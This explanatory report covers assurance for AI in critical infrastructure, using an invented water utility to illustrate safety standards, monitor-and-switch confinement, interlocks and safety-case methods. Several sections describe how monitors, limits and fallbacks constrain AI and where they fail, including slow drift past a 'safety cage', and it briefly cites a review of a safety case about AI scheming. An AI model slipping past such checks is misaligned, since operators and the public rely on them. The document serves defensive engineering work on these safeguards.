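# Assurance requirements for trusting AI systems in critical infrastructure

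## What critical infrastructure, operational AI and assurance are

Critical infrastructure is the set of systems whose failure would seriously harm public safety, health, security or the economy. It includes power grids, waterworks, railways, hospitals, payment networks and telephone networks. The organisations that run these systems, called operators, have automated them for decades and are now using artificial intelligence (AI) to forecast demand, check maintenance requests and, in a few places, adjust the machinery. Whether they should do so depends on assurance, which is justified confidence, based on evidence others can check, that a system will do what its task requires.

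### Infrastructure and how its failures travel

Congress put the US definition of critical infrastructure into law in 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* quotes it as covering "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health and safety. A system qualifies because of the consequences of losing it, regardless of its owner or size. Since the definition includes virtual assets, a computing service could qualify just as a dam could, if enough depended on it.

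The United States divides critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Only a few have their own regulator, according to *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing by control-system suppliers and specialists convened by the International Society of Automation. The regulators' rules tend to bind operators rather than suppliers, although the same suppliers sell to every sector.

Failures spread between sectors partly because the sectors physically depend on each other. Water pumps need electricity, many power stations need cooling water, and both need communications links that themselves need power, so the effects of a long outage in one sector can return to it through the others. AI adds to this interdependence because it helps run these networks and, as Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) point out in *Load-Bearing*, cannot work without them. Failures can also spread through shared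 suppliers. Two waterworks in different states share no pipes, but if they use the same controller or hosted model, one faulty update can reach both on the same day.

### The levels of an industrial system

Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment, such as pumps, breakers and valves. Engineers commonly describe it with the Purdue model, which divides an industrial site into levels, from the machinery at level 0 to the business offices at levels 4 and 5. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security bodies, matched kinds of AI to these levels in guidance issued with agencies from five other countries.

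Level 0 consists of the field devices, which are sensors and the actuators that open a valve or turn a motor. In AI systems, they mostly supply data that models at higher levels learn from. Level 1 consists of the local controllers. The usual type is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small rugged computer that repeatedly reads its sensors, applies its logic and sets its outputs. Some newer controllers also run small, pre-trained models that spot odd readings, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state.

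Level 2 is supervisory control, where control-room staff monitor and operate the process through screens. The software behind the screens is often called SCADA, short for supervisory control and data acquisition. Predictive models use its data to detect early signs of equipment failure and alert the staff. Level 3 contains the systems for a whole site, including the historian, a database of past sensor readings. Models there predict which machines will need maintenance, and some recommend actions to the staff. The agencies expect to find large language models and AI agents on the business networks at levels 4 and 5, often working on data copied out of the plant.

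A prediction model of the kind common at the lower levels takes in numbers, such as water flow, temperature and cloudiness, and outputs others, such as the expected chlorine requirement. A large language model produces text from patterns in its training data, and its engineers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to give answers and take actions through tools. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed in a workshop report that prediction and anomaly detection have a long history in infrastructure, while generative AI and agents are new.

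*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure*, written by suppliers, accepts machine learning in control systems where its behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs give the same output. It says generative AI should never act by itself in a high-consequence control system, though it may inform a person who takes the final decision. This distinction is practical because engineers can test a repeatable system more easily, but a repeatable system can still be wrong. For example, a fixed model can give the same wrong dose every time the same storm conditions occur.

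### What operators let AI do

AI systems differ in how much authority they have to act on their own outputs. A system may only advise, leaving a person to act. It may act within limits, changing settings itself inside a range that simpler equipment enforces. Or it may act alone, with nobody approving individual actions and no specially narrowed range.

Some wastewater treatment plants use AI to advise staff. At a plant in Pima County, Arizona, a model trained on the plant's own records recommends chlorine doses, and staff accept or decline each one. Wastewater Digest's *Operators are building trust in machine learning recommendations at wastewater plants* reports that the plant cut its disinfection chemical feed rates by 49% and kept a perfect record of permit compliance. Both writers work for the engineering firm Jacobs, so the evaluation is not independent. Staff at the plant follow the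 recommendations nearly 100% of the time. At a plant in Woonsocket, Rhode Island, where a similar model advises on another chemical, staff at first followed it only about 40% of the time. Both models have the same formal authority, but the one in Arizona comes close to setting the dose in practice.

Language-model agents are also used in grid operations. The California Independent System Operator, which manages most of the state's high-voltage grid, must check every request to take a line or generator out of service, because a wrong entry can distort the studies that keep the grid stable. It and the software supplier OATI built an assistant that looks for anomalies in these requests and answers questions, citing past requests and operating procedures. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan promised in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, written during the pilot, that staff would make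 the final decisions. Latitude Media reported that one of the assistant's uses is finding the few relevant procedures among hundreds of documents.

The system is now in production. According to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, analysts used to spend about 40 hours on each day of outages. The agents now go through more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers arrive. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, and the account gives no figure for how many faulty requests the agents miss. That figure matters because the reviewers, who still make the decisions, start from a finished report and may look less carefully at whatever it passed over.

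The clearest case of AI acting alone is at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several AI agents directly control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas with a chemical solvent. The agents use reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward, rather than language models. Yokogawa (2025), the company that built them, trained them on a simulator before introducing them in three phases. It reports 10% to 15% less use of solvent and steam, about 5% less power, and far fewer manual interventions, though a detailed evaluation was still under way at the time. Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's existing control system to keep that system's safety functions, which are actions, such as an automatic shutdown, meant to prevent a hazardous event.

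Nobody can say with much confidence how common any of this is. New York's utility regulator began an inquiry in September 2026 to find out, ordering electric, gas and water utilities to file within 60 days an inventory of every AI use in their operations, along with their policies for it (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists uses already known, including outage prediction, customer service, equipment inspection and the analysis of drone images of vegetation near power lines. Most of these are far removed from controlling physical equipment. The regulator does not yet have an adoption rate, and a single percentage would count a customer-service chatbot the same as the agents at Fadhili.

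### Assurance and its neighbours

Trust is an attitude, and assurance requires showing that the evidence warrants it. The staff in Pima County evidently trust their model, and the acceptance rate measures how much, but people can accept bad advice as readily as good. The plant's compliance record is some evidence that their trust is warranted. It would be stronger evidence if it came with an account of the storms, sensor faults and unusual inflows that occurred while the model was in use.

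Safety and security are properties a system may have, and assurance is the grounds for believing that it has them. CISA and ASD's ACSC use "safety" to mean physical safety, since OT can injure people or damage property, and "security" to mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. A secure dosing model can still be unsafe, for example if it recommends too little chlorine because the river has changed. CSET found that organisations often struggle to tell AI safety from AI security and are unsure which guidance to apply.

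Compliance means meeting a rule. An operator can comply with every applicable rule and still have no good grounds for believing that its AI will work, especially in a sector with no regulator to write them. A soundly engineered system can also fail to comply because it lacks the paperwork that the law requires.

Control is one of three conditions that bear on whether an operator can justify relying on AI. It means that the operator can decide who provides the computing, the data and the model, and who may change them. Without control, a supplier can change or withdraw the system whenever it chooses, and the operator finds out when its own plant is affected.

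Traceability means that linked records let an investigator follow an event from the input, through the model and controller, to the physical effect. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) doubts that most utilities could trace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons. A utility that cannot do so cannot tell whether a sensor is failing, the model has drifted or an intruder has changed the data, so it may fix the wrong problem and then switch the AI back on.

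Availability is the share of time that people can use a service when they need it. If the AI stops and the staff have no workable way to carry on without it, the service stops too. Pendleton and colleagues warn that at a water utility, the pipes could run dry. The three conditions are not enough by themselves, because an operator may own its model, record everything and never lose service, and still dose the water wrongly. There must also be evidence that the model's answers are right, and someone competent to check that evidence.

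### A water utility with two kinds of AI

Aldermere Water is an invented utility that supplies 300,000 people with 90 million litres of drinking water a day, but its parts have real counterparts. The Los Angeles County Sanitation Districts are taking part in a full-scale test of machine learning for real-time disinfection control, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning* (2026). RLCore sells reinforcement learning to water utilities, and WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* lists chemical dosing and pumping among its best uses. The equipment maker Xylem describes a Virginia utility that has piloted generative AI for power use and dosing, and has worked with other utilities on a system of agents.

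Aldermere adds chlorine as water enters a contact tank. The water takes 30 minutes to pass through, and an analyser at the outlet measures the residual, which is the chlorine left over.

| Level | What Aldermere has | What it may do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, chlorine analysers, water pumps, dosing pumps | Measure and move the water |
| 1 | Controllers | Keep the dose between 1.0 and 2.5 milligrams per litre; refuse any change above 0.1 in one step |
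| 1 | A separate hard-wired relay | Stop the dosing pumps if the residual exceeds 4 milligrams per litre; close the outlet if it falls below 0.3 |
| 2 | Control-room screens, two staff on each shift | Accept or reject pump schedules; switch the AI off |
| 3 | A prediction model on Aldermere's own server | Set a new dose every 15 minutes, without approval |
| 4 | A language-model agent hosted by a supplier | Draft a 24-hour pump schedule and a residual target every six hours, for staff to accept |

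The prediction model therefore acts within limits, making about 35,000 dosing decisions a year. The agent only gives advice, which it does 1,460 times a year. It reads weather reports, electricity prices and maintenance orders, which the prediction model cannot use.

With the AI running, the chlorine dose averages 1.5 milligrams per litre, or 135 kilograms a day. When the AI is unavailable or distrusted, Aldermere switches to a fallback mode, with a constant dose of 1.8 milligrams per litre and pumps that start and stop based on reservoir level. This mode uses 162 kilograms of chlorine a day and more electricity, but it needs no model or outside connection.

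The dose limits alone do not make the water safe. After a storm the river carries more organic matter, which uses up chlorine, so a dose well inside the limits can leave too little residual chlorine. Nearly 1.9 million litres enter the tank before the analyser detects the mistake. The relay would then close the outlet to protect the public, and supply would depend on the reservoirs, which hold 60 million litres, or 16 hours of average demand.

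The supplier promises that the agent will be available 99.5% of the time, which allows almost 44 hours of downtime a year. Aldermere's own server is available 99.9% of the time, with about nine hours of downtime a year. The supplier may replace the underlying model at 30 days' notice. It keeps the agent's records for 30 days, whereas Aldermere keeps its sensor readings for five years.

People who want AI in such a plant to be trustworthy disagree about where to focus. Those who would confine the AI assume that both models will sometimes be wrong, so they rely on the relay, the dose limits and the fallback mode to keep errors harmless. Advocates of the assurance case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is fit for a stated use in a stated setting, want Aldermere to show that the models themselves are good enough for the work. Supporters of governance want risk frameworks and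 law to make named people responsible for finding and managing the dangers for as long as the system is in use. Those who favour operator control think Aldermere should control the computing, the data and the models, because it cannot rely on an AI that a supplier is free to change or withdraw.

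## The case for confining AI and trusting the protection around it

Engineers who would confine AI expect it to be wrong some of the time. They think an operator doesn't need to trust a learned model, one whose behaviour comes from data instead of written rules, if simpler and fully tested equipment keeps the model's errors from causing accidents.

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* traces the idea to the 1990s, when nuclear plants were replacing analogue safety circuits with software. The programs were too long for formal methods, which prove mathematically what software will do. So for some of the highest-impact systems, engineers placed a small logic device around the software. The device was simple enough to test completely, and it kept the software within set bounds.

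Christian Agrell, who directs an AI research programme at the Norwegian certification company DNV, applies the same reasoning to AI in an opinion piece for Digi.no, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing", 2026). Safety-critical systems have never depended on faultless people or components. An autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and choose a course that risks a collision, so something else has to detect the error and intervene, such as an independent monitor, a fixed limit or a person who can overrule the AI. Agrell thinks the question "is this AI safe?" has no clear answer, and would instead ask what can go wrong when the AI does one particular job. Nobody then has to explain every calculation inside the model, but the operator still has to document that this use is safe enough when the model fails.

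### Safety functions and how rarely they may fail

IEC 61508, the main international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, defines a safety function as one that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against a specific hazardous event. Aldermere's relay performs two such functions, one for too much chlorine and one for too little.

The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), which limit how often a safety function may fail. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that the measure depends on how often the function has to act. A function that has to act no more than once a year is in low-demand mode, and its target is the average probability that it fails dangerously when called on. For functions that act more often, or continuously, the target is a rate of dangerous failures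 per hour.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failing when called on | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 in a million hours |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 to 10 in 10 million hours |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 to 10 in 100 million hours |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 to 10 in a billion hours |

Each range includes its lower figure and excludes its upper one. A household smoke alarm is a typical low-demand device. Its sensor is always on, but there may never be a fire, and the alarm can break without anyone noticing. That is why it has a test button, and why industrial safety functions need regular tests too.

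### What the standards allow AI to do

The second edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 2010, and a companion on AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, followed in January 2024. The companion is a technical report, so it informs engineers without imposing requirements. Its text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), notes that the mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some forbid it.

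TR 5469 sorts AI partly by how well engineers can check it. Engineers can assess class I AI under the existing standards, as they would ordinary software. A simple formula whose parameters an engineer set by hand may fit this class. Class II AI cannot fully meet those standards, but extra methods can make up the difference. For class III AI, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. Deep learning models tend to be class II or III.

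The report also sorts AI by how it is used. At usage level A, the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B, engineers use it only while developing that system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, the AI cannot affect the safety function because engineers have separated the two and constrained what the AI can do. Existing standards are enough for every class of AI at level D, and the AI may even keep learning while in use. At the other levels, class II AI needs additional requirements, and class III AI has no known route to acceptance.

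Confinement amounts to an attempt to reach level D. KAN is a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work. Its paper *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* objected that an early version of the scheme ignored the risk from the system as a whole, so an AI could get the same grade in a small machine as in a chemical plant.

Binding requirements are on their way but incomplete. IEC has prepared a third edition of IEC 61508 whose scope addresses AI. A draft on the website of BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software, and class II software if it also meets ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a German project listing, TS 22440 will include rules for using non-AI safety functions to guard an AI system, which confinement needs. But the part containing worked examples was still a committee draft when comments closed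 in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*. An IEC catalogue entry shows that voting on one part of the new IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026, but still lists the edition as "in development". For now, operators have the 2010 standard and a report advising them how to apply it to AI.

### How a monitor-and-switch design works

In a monitor-and-switch design the AI proposes an action, a simple checker compares the proposal with safe limits, and a proven controller takes over if the proposal fails. Aldermere could build one from equipment it already has:

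1. Every 15 minutes the controller checks the model's inputs. If the river's flow or cloudiness is outside the range in which engineers tested the model, the controller ignores the model.
2. Otherwise the model proposes a dose, say 1.2 milligrams per litre when the present dose is 1.5.
3. The controller compares the proposal with its limits. A dose of 1.2 lies between 1.0 and 2.5, but a change of 0.3 is larger than the permitted 0.1, so the proposal fails.
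4. The controller disconnects the model and moves the dose, 0.1 at a time, to the constant 1.8 of the fallback mode.
5. An alarm alerts the control-room staff, who leave the model off until they know why it made the proposal.

The relay has no part in any of this. It acts on the chlorine in the water, whichever controller set the dose.

TR 5469 also describes a "safety cage", which restricts the AI's output but leaves the AI in control. That is closer to what Aldermere has now, and it lets through errors that build up gradually. A faulty model could lower the dose from 1.5 to 1.0 in about an hour, in steps of 0.1 every 15 minutes, without failing any check.

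The checker also has to act while the back-up controller can still rescue the process. At Aldermere, a corrected dose takes 30 minutes to cross the contact tank and reach the outlet. If the residual could fall by another 0.2 milligrams per litre in that time, the controller would have to switch at 0.5 rather than at the relay's limit of 0.3. Control theory generalises this calculation with a barrier function, which marks out the conditions from which the back-up can keep the process safe even under a stated worst case. The controller switches before the process leaves those conditions.

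Engineers could make the limits very tight, but they would lose the benefit they bought the AI for. The consultancy Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the UK nuclear regulator, separates the conditions in which a system is safe from those in which it is effective. A robot that never moves, for example, is safe but not effective. Aldermere's model saves 27 kilograms of chlorine a day by averaging 1.5 milligrams per litre instead of 1.8. If the controller blocked any dose below 1.7 milligrams per litre, the model could save at most 9 kilograms a day. Adelard adds that if every output within the bounds is safe, a random number generator confined to those bounds would also be safe. An operator therefore still needs some evidence that the AI is better than the conventional controller it replaces.

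A harder problem arises when a storm makes a dose inside the limits too low. Suppose the safe dose rises to 2.2 and the model stays at 1.5. Every check still passes because the dose has not changed, leaving only the relay as protection. Adelard doubts that conventional software can work out the correct answer for every input, since an operator with such software would use it in place of the AI. But a checker only needs to recognise a dangerous answer, and a crude rule such as "at least 2.2 whenever the river is this cloudy" may do that, though it would waste some chlorine. Confinement works best for tasks like this, where the most efficient action is hard to find but an unsafe one is easy to recognise.

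### What the cyber agencies and suppliers recommend

Nine government agencies gave similar advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the guidance that matched kinds of AI to the levels of an industrial site. Published on 3 December, it sets out four principles. Operators should understand AI, including how it fails and which manual skills staff may lose by relying on it. They should consider whether AI suits the OT setting or established technology would do. They should establish governance and assurance, which includes testing the AI away from the live plant and setting thresholds at which the plant returns to non-AI control. Finally, they should embed oversight and failsafe practices by logging the AI's inputs and outputs, setting safe operating bounds, and planning how to bypass it.

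The guidance is voluntary, and much of it concerns management more than confinement. But it states that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because they can produce plausible falsehoods.

The agencies also prefer data to flow one way. The plant pushes readings out to the AI, which gets no standing connection back in, so an intruder who takes over the AI does not gain a path to the pumps. Aldermere's language-model agent can work this way because staff enter any schedule they accept, but the prediction model can't because it has to send doses to the controllers.

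Human approval is harder to arrange. CISA and its partners want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly because trouble can escalate before staff notice it. Taken literally, that would mean approving about 35,000 doses a year at Aldermere, and staff who approve something every 15 minutes are unlikely to examine each one. The guidance also allows a lighter arrangement, in which a person steps in when a safety threshold is crossed or a sensor disagrees. Aldermere might ask for approval only when the model proposes a dose below 1.3.

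The "bright line" in *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* puts the human in a different place. The paper sorts uses of AI by how much damage the controlled system could do. Its working group included staff of ABB, Honeywell, Rockwell Automation and Schneider Electric, but the paper is not an official position of the International Society of Automation.

| Criticality of the controlled system | Generative AI | Machine learning |
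|---|---|---|
| Highest, such as a reactor's safety systems | May guide staff; a person decides | May act alone, even in advanced safety systems |
| Middle | May recommend specific actions; a person decides | May act alone |
| Lowest | May take limited actions alone | May act alone |

"Command broker" is the suppliers' term for the person who decides. The suppliers would also have specialists attack both kinds of AI in tests before anyone uses them in the top two rows.

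The suppliers would let Aldermere's prediction model run without approval, while the agencies would want more human involvement. The suppliers' case depends on machine learning being deterministic and therefore testable. This is weaker than it looks, because the same briefing describes machine learning that keeps adjusting itself as it runs, and a model that has changed since testing is no longer the model that passed. Even a deterministic model can be class III under TR 5469, which has no accepted method for using class III models in a safety system. The agencies' caution seems better founded for the most critical uses, at least until a supplier can show that its model is more than repeatable.

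### Why the AI's error rate still matters

Aldermere's relay is an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous condition regardless of what the main controls are doing. Suppose it fails once in 1,000 demands, which puts it in SIL 2, just short of SIL 3. Suppose also that once a year the prediction model sets an unsafe dose, one that would send badly disinfected water to customers if the relay did not close the outlet.

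Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* explains that engineers derive the failure probability they need from the demand rate and the rate of hazardous events they can tolerate. The same relation also works in the other direction:

1 unsafe dose a year × 0.001 = 0.001 hazardous events a year

That is once in 1,000 years. If the model sets ten unsafe doses a year, the result is 0.01 a year, or once in 100 years. The relay is unchanged, but the public's risk is ten times as high because the model is worse.

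Ten demands a year also take the relay out of low-demand mode, so Aldermere can no longer rely on its low-demand rating. The true figure now depends on how the relay fails, which Aldermere therefore needs to know. If the relay sticks at random on one demand in 1,000, then 0.01 a year is right. But its only weakness may be a hidden fault that arises about once in 500 years and lasts until the next annual test, half a year later on average. This also gives a 0.001 probability of failure at any one demand, but the first unsafe dose after the fault does the harm and staff then repair the relay, so the rate of harm cannot go much above 0.002 a year however bad the model is.

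For the relay to stay in low-demand mode, the model may set no more than one unsafe dose in about 35,000, even if nothing else ever triggers the relay. Confinement was supposed to spare the operator from having to prove things about the model, but the operator must still prove that the model meets this limit, which takes far more operating experience than a short trial provides.

TR 5469 anticipates the problem. Its example of level C is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. Aldermere's prediction model does this, so even with the separate relay it belongs in level C rather than level D, where its quality would be irrelevant to safety. Defenders of confinement can answer that the relay still makes the safety target much easier to meet. Without it, limiting hazardous events to one in 1,000 years would require a model that set no more than one unsafe dose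 in 35 million.

### Objections and replies

Some services have no simple safe state. Closing Aldermere's outlet protects the public only until the reservoirs run out, which takes 16 hours at average demand. A grid operator who cuts off a city as a precaution causes the outage they were trying to prevent. Adelard also thinks that AI will often do work that has no conventional back-up, so control will pass to a person, who may not be ready for it.

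The usual reply is to give AI only those jobs that simpler automation can already do, if less efficiently. CISA and its partners ask for this when they tell operators to ensure that any AI-enabled process can revert to traditional automation or manual control. This works well for chlorine dosing but poorly for tasks that only the AI can perform. Even at Aldermere the fallback needs checking, because a constant dose of 1.8 would also have been too low in the storm described above. The utility would have to set a higher fallback dose for bad weather and pay for the extra chlorine.

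Advice can do harm without crossing any limit. Suppose the language-model agent drafts a pump schedule that saves electricity by running the reservoirs down to 20 million litres on the night before a storm. Each pump is within its limits and the staff accept the plan. If the relay then closes the outlet, Aldermere has about five hours of water instead of 16. The interlock works correctly, but it depends on a reserve that the schedule has mostly used up.

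*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* gives a similar illustrative case from the electricity sector. An AI assistant uses a machine-learning forecast to advise a staff member on how much power an electric-vehicle charging station may draw. The forecast is wrong, the staff member follows the advice, and the feeder (the line that supplies the area) is overloaded and disconnects from the grid, even though a command broker was in place throughout. Adelard points out that people have particular trouble spotting what an AI has left out, and that good performance on easy cases encourages them to trust it on hard ones. Human intervention can even add risk, as in TR 5469's example of a driver who takes over from an overcautious car without realising that there is ice on the road.

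Advocates of confinement reply that software can check advice as well as actions. For the overloaded feeder, the suppliers propose comparing the plan with live readings from the grid. Adelard suggests testing a planned sequence of actions on a simulated plant. Aldermere could reject any schedule that takes the reservoirs below 40 million litres. Such rules are easy to implement, but they work only against dangers that someone anticipated, and a language model's bad plans can vary much more than a dosing model's bad doses.

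The most damaging objection is that the model and the relay may share a sensor. Multiplying 1 by 0.001 is valid only if the model's errors and the relay's failures are independent. Suppose both read the same chlorine analyser, and it drifts until it shows 0.45 when the true residual is 0.25. The model doesn't raise the dose because the reading is high enough, and the relay leaves the outlet open because the reading is above 0.3. One fault has caused the unsafe dose and disabled the protection against it, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If the analyser drifts like this once in 20 years, Aldermere can expect 0.05 hazardous events a year, 50 times the calculated figure.

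Engineers have long dealt with this problem by making the protection different from the system it guards, as well as separate from it. The relay should have its own analyser, preferably one that works on another principle, and staff should test water samples by hand. IEC has added requirements on common-cause failures to the third edition of its standard. A checker that is a learned model needs the same scrutiny, because if it learned from the same records as the dosing model, it may fail to recognise the same storms. Adelard advises against relying heavily on today's methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and against treating a model's own confidence score as a probability. For now, the last line of protection should therefore be something like Aldermere's relay, with a sensor that the AI does not use.

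## The case for a reasoned argument that the AI itself is fit for use

Even with its relay, Aldermere has to show that the dosing model sets no more than about one unsafe dose a year. Advocates of the assurance case want the utility to justify this claim in writing for its particular model, plant and river. They don't accept general statements that a model is accurate or trustworthy, because the same model could dose one river well and another dangerously.

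Safety engineers were making reasoned arguments that systems were fit for use long before machine learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the safety case, an assurance case about safety, to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under this approach, the regulator sets a goal and the operator argues that its design meets it. The approach can therefore cover technology that has no detailed rules yet.

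### Claims, evidence and defeaters

An assurance case starts from a claim, a statement that must be either true or false, such as "the model sets no more than one unsafe dose a year". Few claims this broad can be checked directly, so the author breaks them into sub-claims narrow enough to support with evidence, such as a test result or a calibration record. The argument explains why the claim must be true if the sub-claims are. Authors sometimes leave out the argument. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published AI case in which the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack rested directly on evidence, with no argument connecting them.

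Assumptions are statements the author relies on without proving. Aldermere's model predicts how much chlorine the water will use up in the contact tank, and the dose is that prediction plus the target residual. With a target of 0.6 milligrams per litre, the prediction can be 0.3 too low before the residual reaches the relay's limit of 0.3. The author might assume that the target never falls below 0.6. If the language-model agent drafts a target of 0.4 and the staff accept it, the prediction can be only 0.1 too low, and tests that allowed an error of 0.3 no longer support the claim.

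A defeater is a stated reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted real examples into seven broad categories because engineers had no structured way to search for them. Once someone raises a defeater, the argument's author can refute it with evidence, change the claim, or ask whoever is responsible for the system to accept the remaining risk.

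### The York method, stage by stage

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a University of York method for building a safety case while developers build the model. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with a written part of the argument, and developers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem.

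In Stage 1, engineers set the scope by starting from the hazards of the whole plant and listing the safety requirements that the model must meet. Other equipment can shorten this list. Aldermere's controller, for example, caps the dose at 2.5 milligrams per litre, so the model cannot push the residual above the relay's upper limit of 4. The model's only safety requirement therefore concerns too little chlorine.

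In stage 2 the engineers translate these requirements into ones they can measure in the model, and record how experts or simulations confirmed the translation. The new requirements must cover both performance and robustness (how well the model works on inputs that differ from its training data). Aldermere might require that the model never underestimate chlorine use by more than 0.3, even when the cloudiness sensor reads 10% low. An average accuracy score would not be enough, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is much worse than misreading it as 30.

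In Stage 3, the developers write and justify requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. They then produce three separate data sets, a log of how they made them, and results showing whether the data meet the requirements. One example in the guidance is a model for predicting kidney failure, where 93.6% of the training records came from men. Completeness soon becomes difficult. Recognising 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction involves 16,856 combinations. The developers have to find the combinations missing from the data and explain why they do not matter.

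Stage 4 is training, which produces the model, the results of the developers' own tests, and a log of the reasons for each important decision. In stage 5, people sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on the third data set, which they have kept hidden and filled with cases likely to make it fail. They must check every safety requirement at least once, by testing or mathematical proof, and produce the results and a log of how they kept the data hidden.

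In stage 6 the engineers install the model and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. They produce the test results and a log of the errors they expect from the model, and they must show that the system can tolerate those errors. This stage can find faults in how the model and the plant work together. Suppose a storm raises the dose Aldermere needs by 0.8 in an hour. The model predicts this correctly, but the controller limits changes to 0.1 every 15 minutes, so the dose can rise by only 0.4 and the residual falls to 0.2. Before using the model, Aldermere would have to set a higher limit for increases than for decreases.

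The full AMLAS process yields 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked safety case for a car's emergency braking system. But AMLAS takes the safety requirements of the wider plant as given, so it does not catch mistakes in them. It also focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, which suits a dosing model trained on past records but not the reinforcement-learning agents at the Fadhili gas plant. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to such agents, though its running example is a delivery vehicle and the demonstration with a physical robot is still to come.

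### Assurance 2.0 and its authors' warnings

A team could complete all six stages and still reason badly. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International proposed a stricter way of arguing that allows only five kinds of step. One is to make a vague claim precise, for example by turning "the water is safe" into "the residual is at least 0.3". Another is to replace a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as replacing a claim about the real tank with one about a simulated tank. The remaining steps are to split a claim into parts, calculate one quantity from others, and attach evidence.

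If the sub-claims are true, the claim above them should be certain. Suppose Aldermere shows that its model works in dry weather and in storms, and concludes that it works in all weather. This follows only if every day is dry or stormy, and a day of melting snow may be neither. Assurance 2.0 requires the author to state this condition as a separate side-claim and support it. The finished argument should also be indefeasible, meaning that its authors cannot think of any new information that would change their conclusion.

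Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, also want authors to ask how much a piece of evidence adds to their belief in a claim, and whether it would fit the opposite claim equally well. Suppose Aldermere thinks its model is equally likely to handle storms well or badly, and that a good model would pass a certain test 99% of the time. If the test covers mostly calm days, a bad model might pass 95% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is good by 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or 1.04, and raises Aldermere's confidence from 50% to only 51%. If the test covers storms and a bad model would pass 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 9.9 and raises confidence from 50% to 91%.

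This calculation is weak because somebody has to guess the percentages. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a real case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. It made them examine the evidence from several angles, but they found the likelihoods highly subjective and the results not directly useful. Aldermere would probably gain most from asking whether a bad model would also have passed the test, without putting a number on the answer.

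The 2025 paper warns of three ways AI assurance might go wrong. One is that it may address the wrong risks. Bloomfield and Rushby think that AI developers' commitments concentrate on catastrophes caused by malicious users and neglect the harm that fairly good AI can do through ordinary mistakes in ordinary jobs. They say that no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify that a system met its safety requirements, and that the requirements themselves were at fault, as with the Boeing 737 MAX, where engineers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Similarly, a perfect test of Aldermere's model would not help if nobody had considered that a chlorine analyser might drift.

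The second danger is that the techniques may be too weak. Developers do not understand in detail how a learned model works, so they test it from outside with random inputs, simulated attacks and small disturbances. Bloomfield and Rushby say these methods give very low confidence, and that critical systems need different methods rather than more effort with the same ones. Like the engineers who would confine the AI, they recommend simple, well-tested guards around it. The last danger is that the public and other users may not learn what the assurance has established. Full cases are often very large, so Bloomfield and Rushby want evaluators to publish a short statement of why the system is safe and where people may use it.

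### An argument for the dosing model

Part of a case for Aldermere's model might look like this. The top claim names an operating envelope, which is the range of conditions in which a system has been shown to work. Cloudiness is measured in standard turbidity units.

| Part | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | With cloudiness up to 40 units and water between 4 and 22°C, the model sets no more than one unsafe dose a year | The three sub-claims |
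| Sub-claim 1 | A dose is unsafe only if the model underestimates chlorine use by more than 0.3 milligrams per litre | Laboratory tests on river water; a chemist's review; a rule that staff never accept a target residual below 0.6 |
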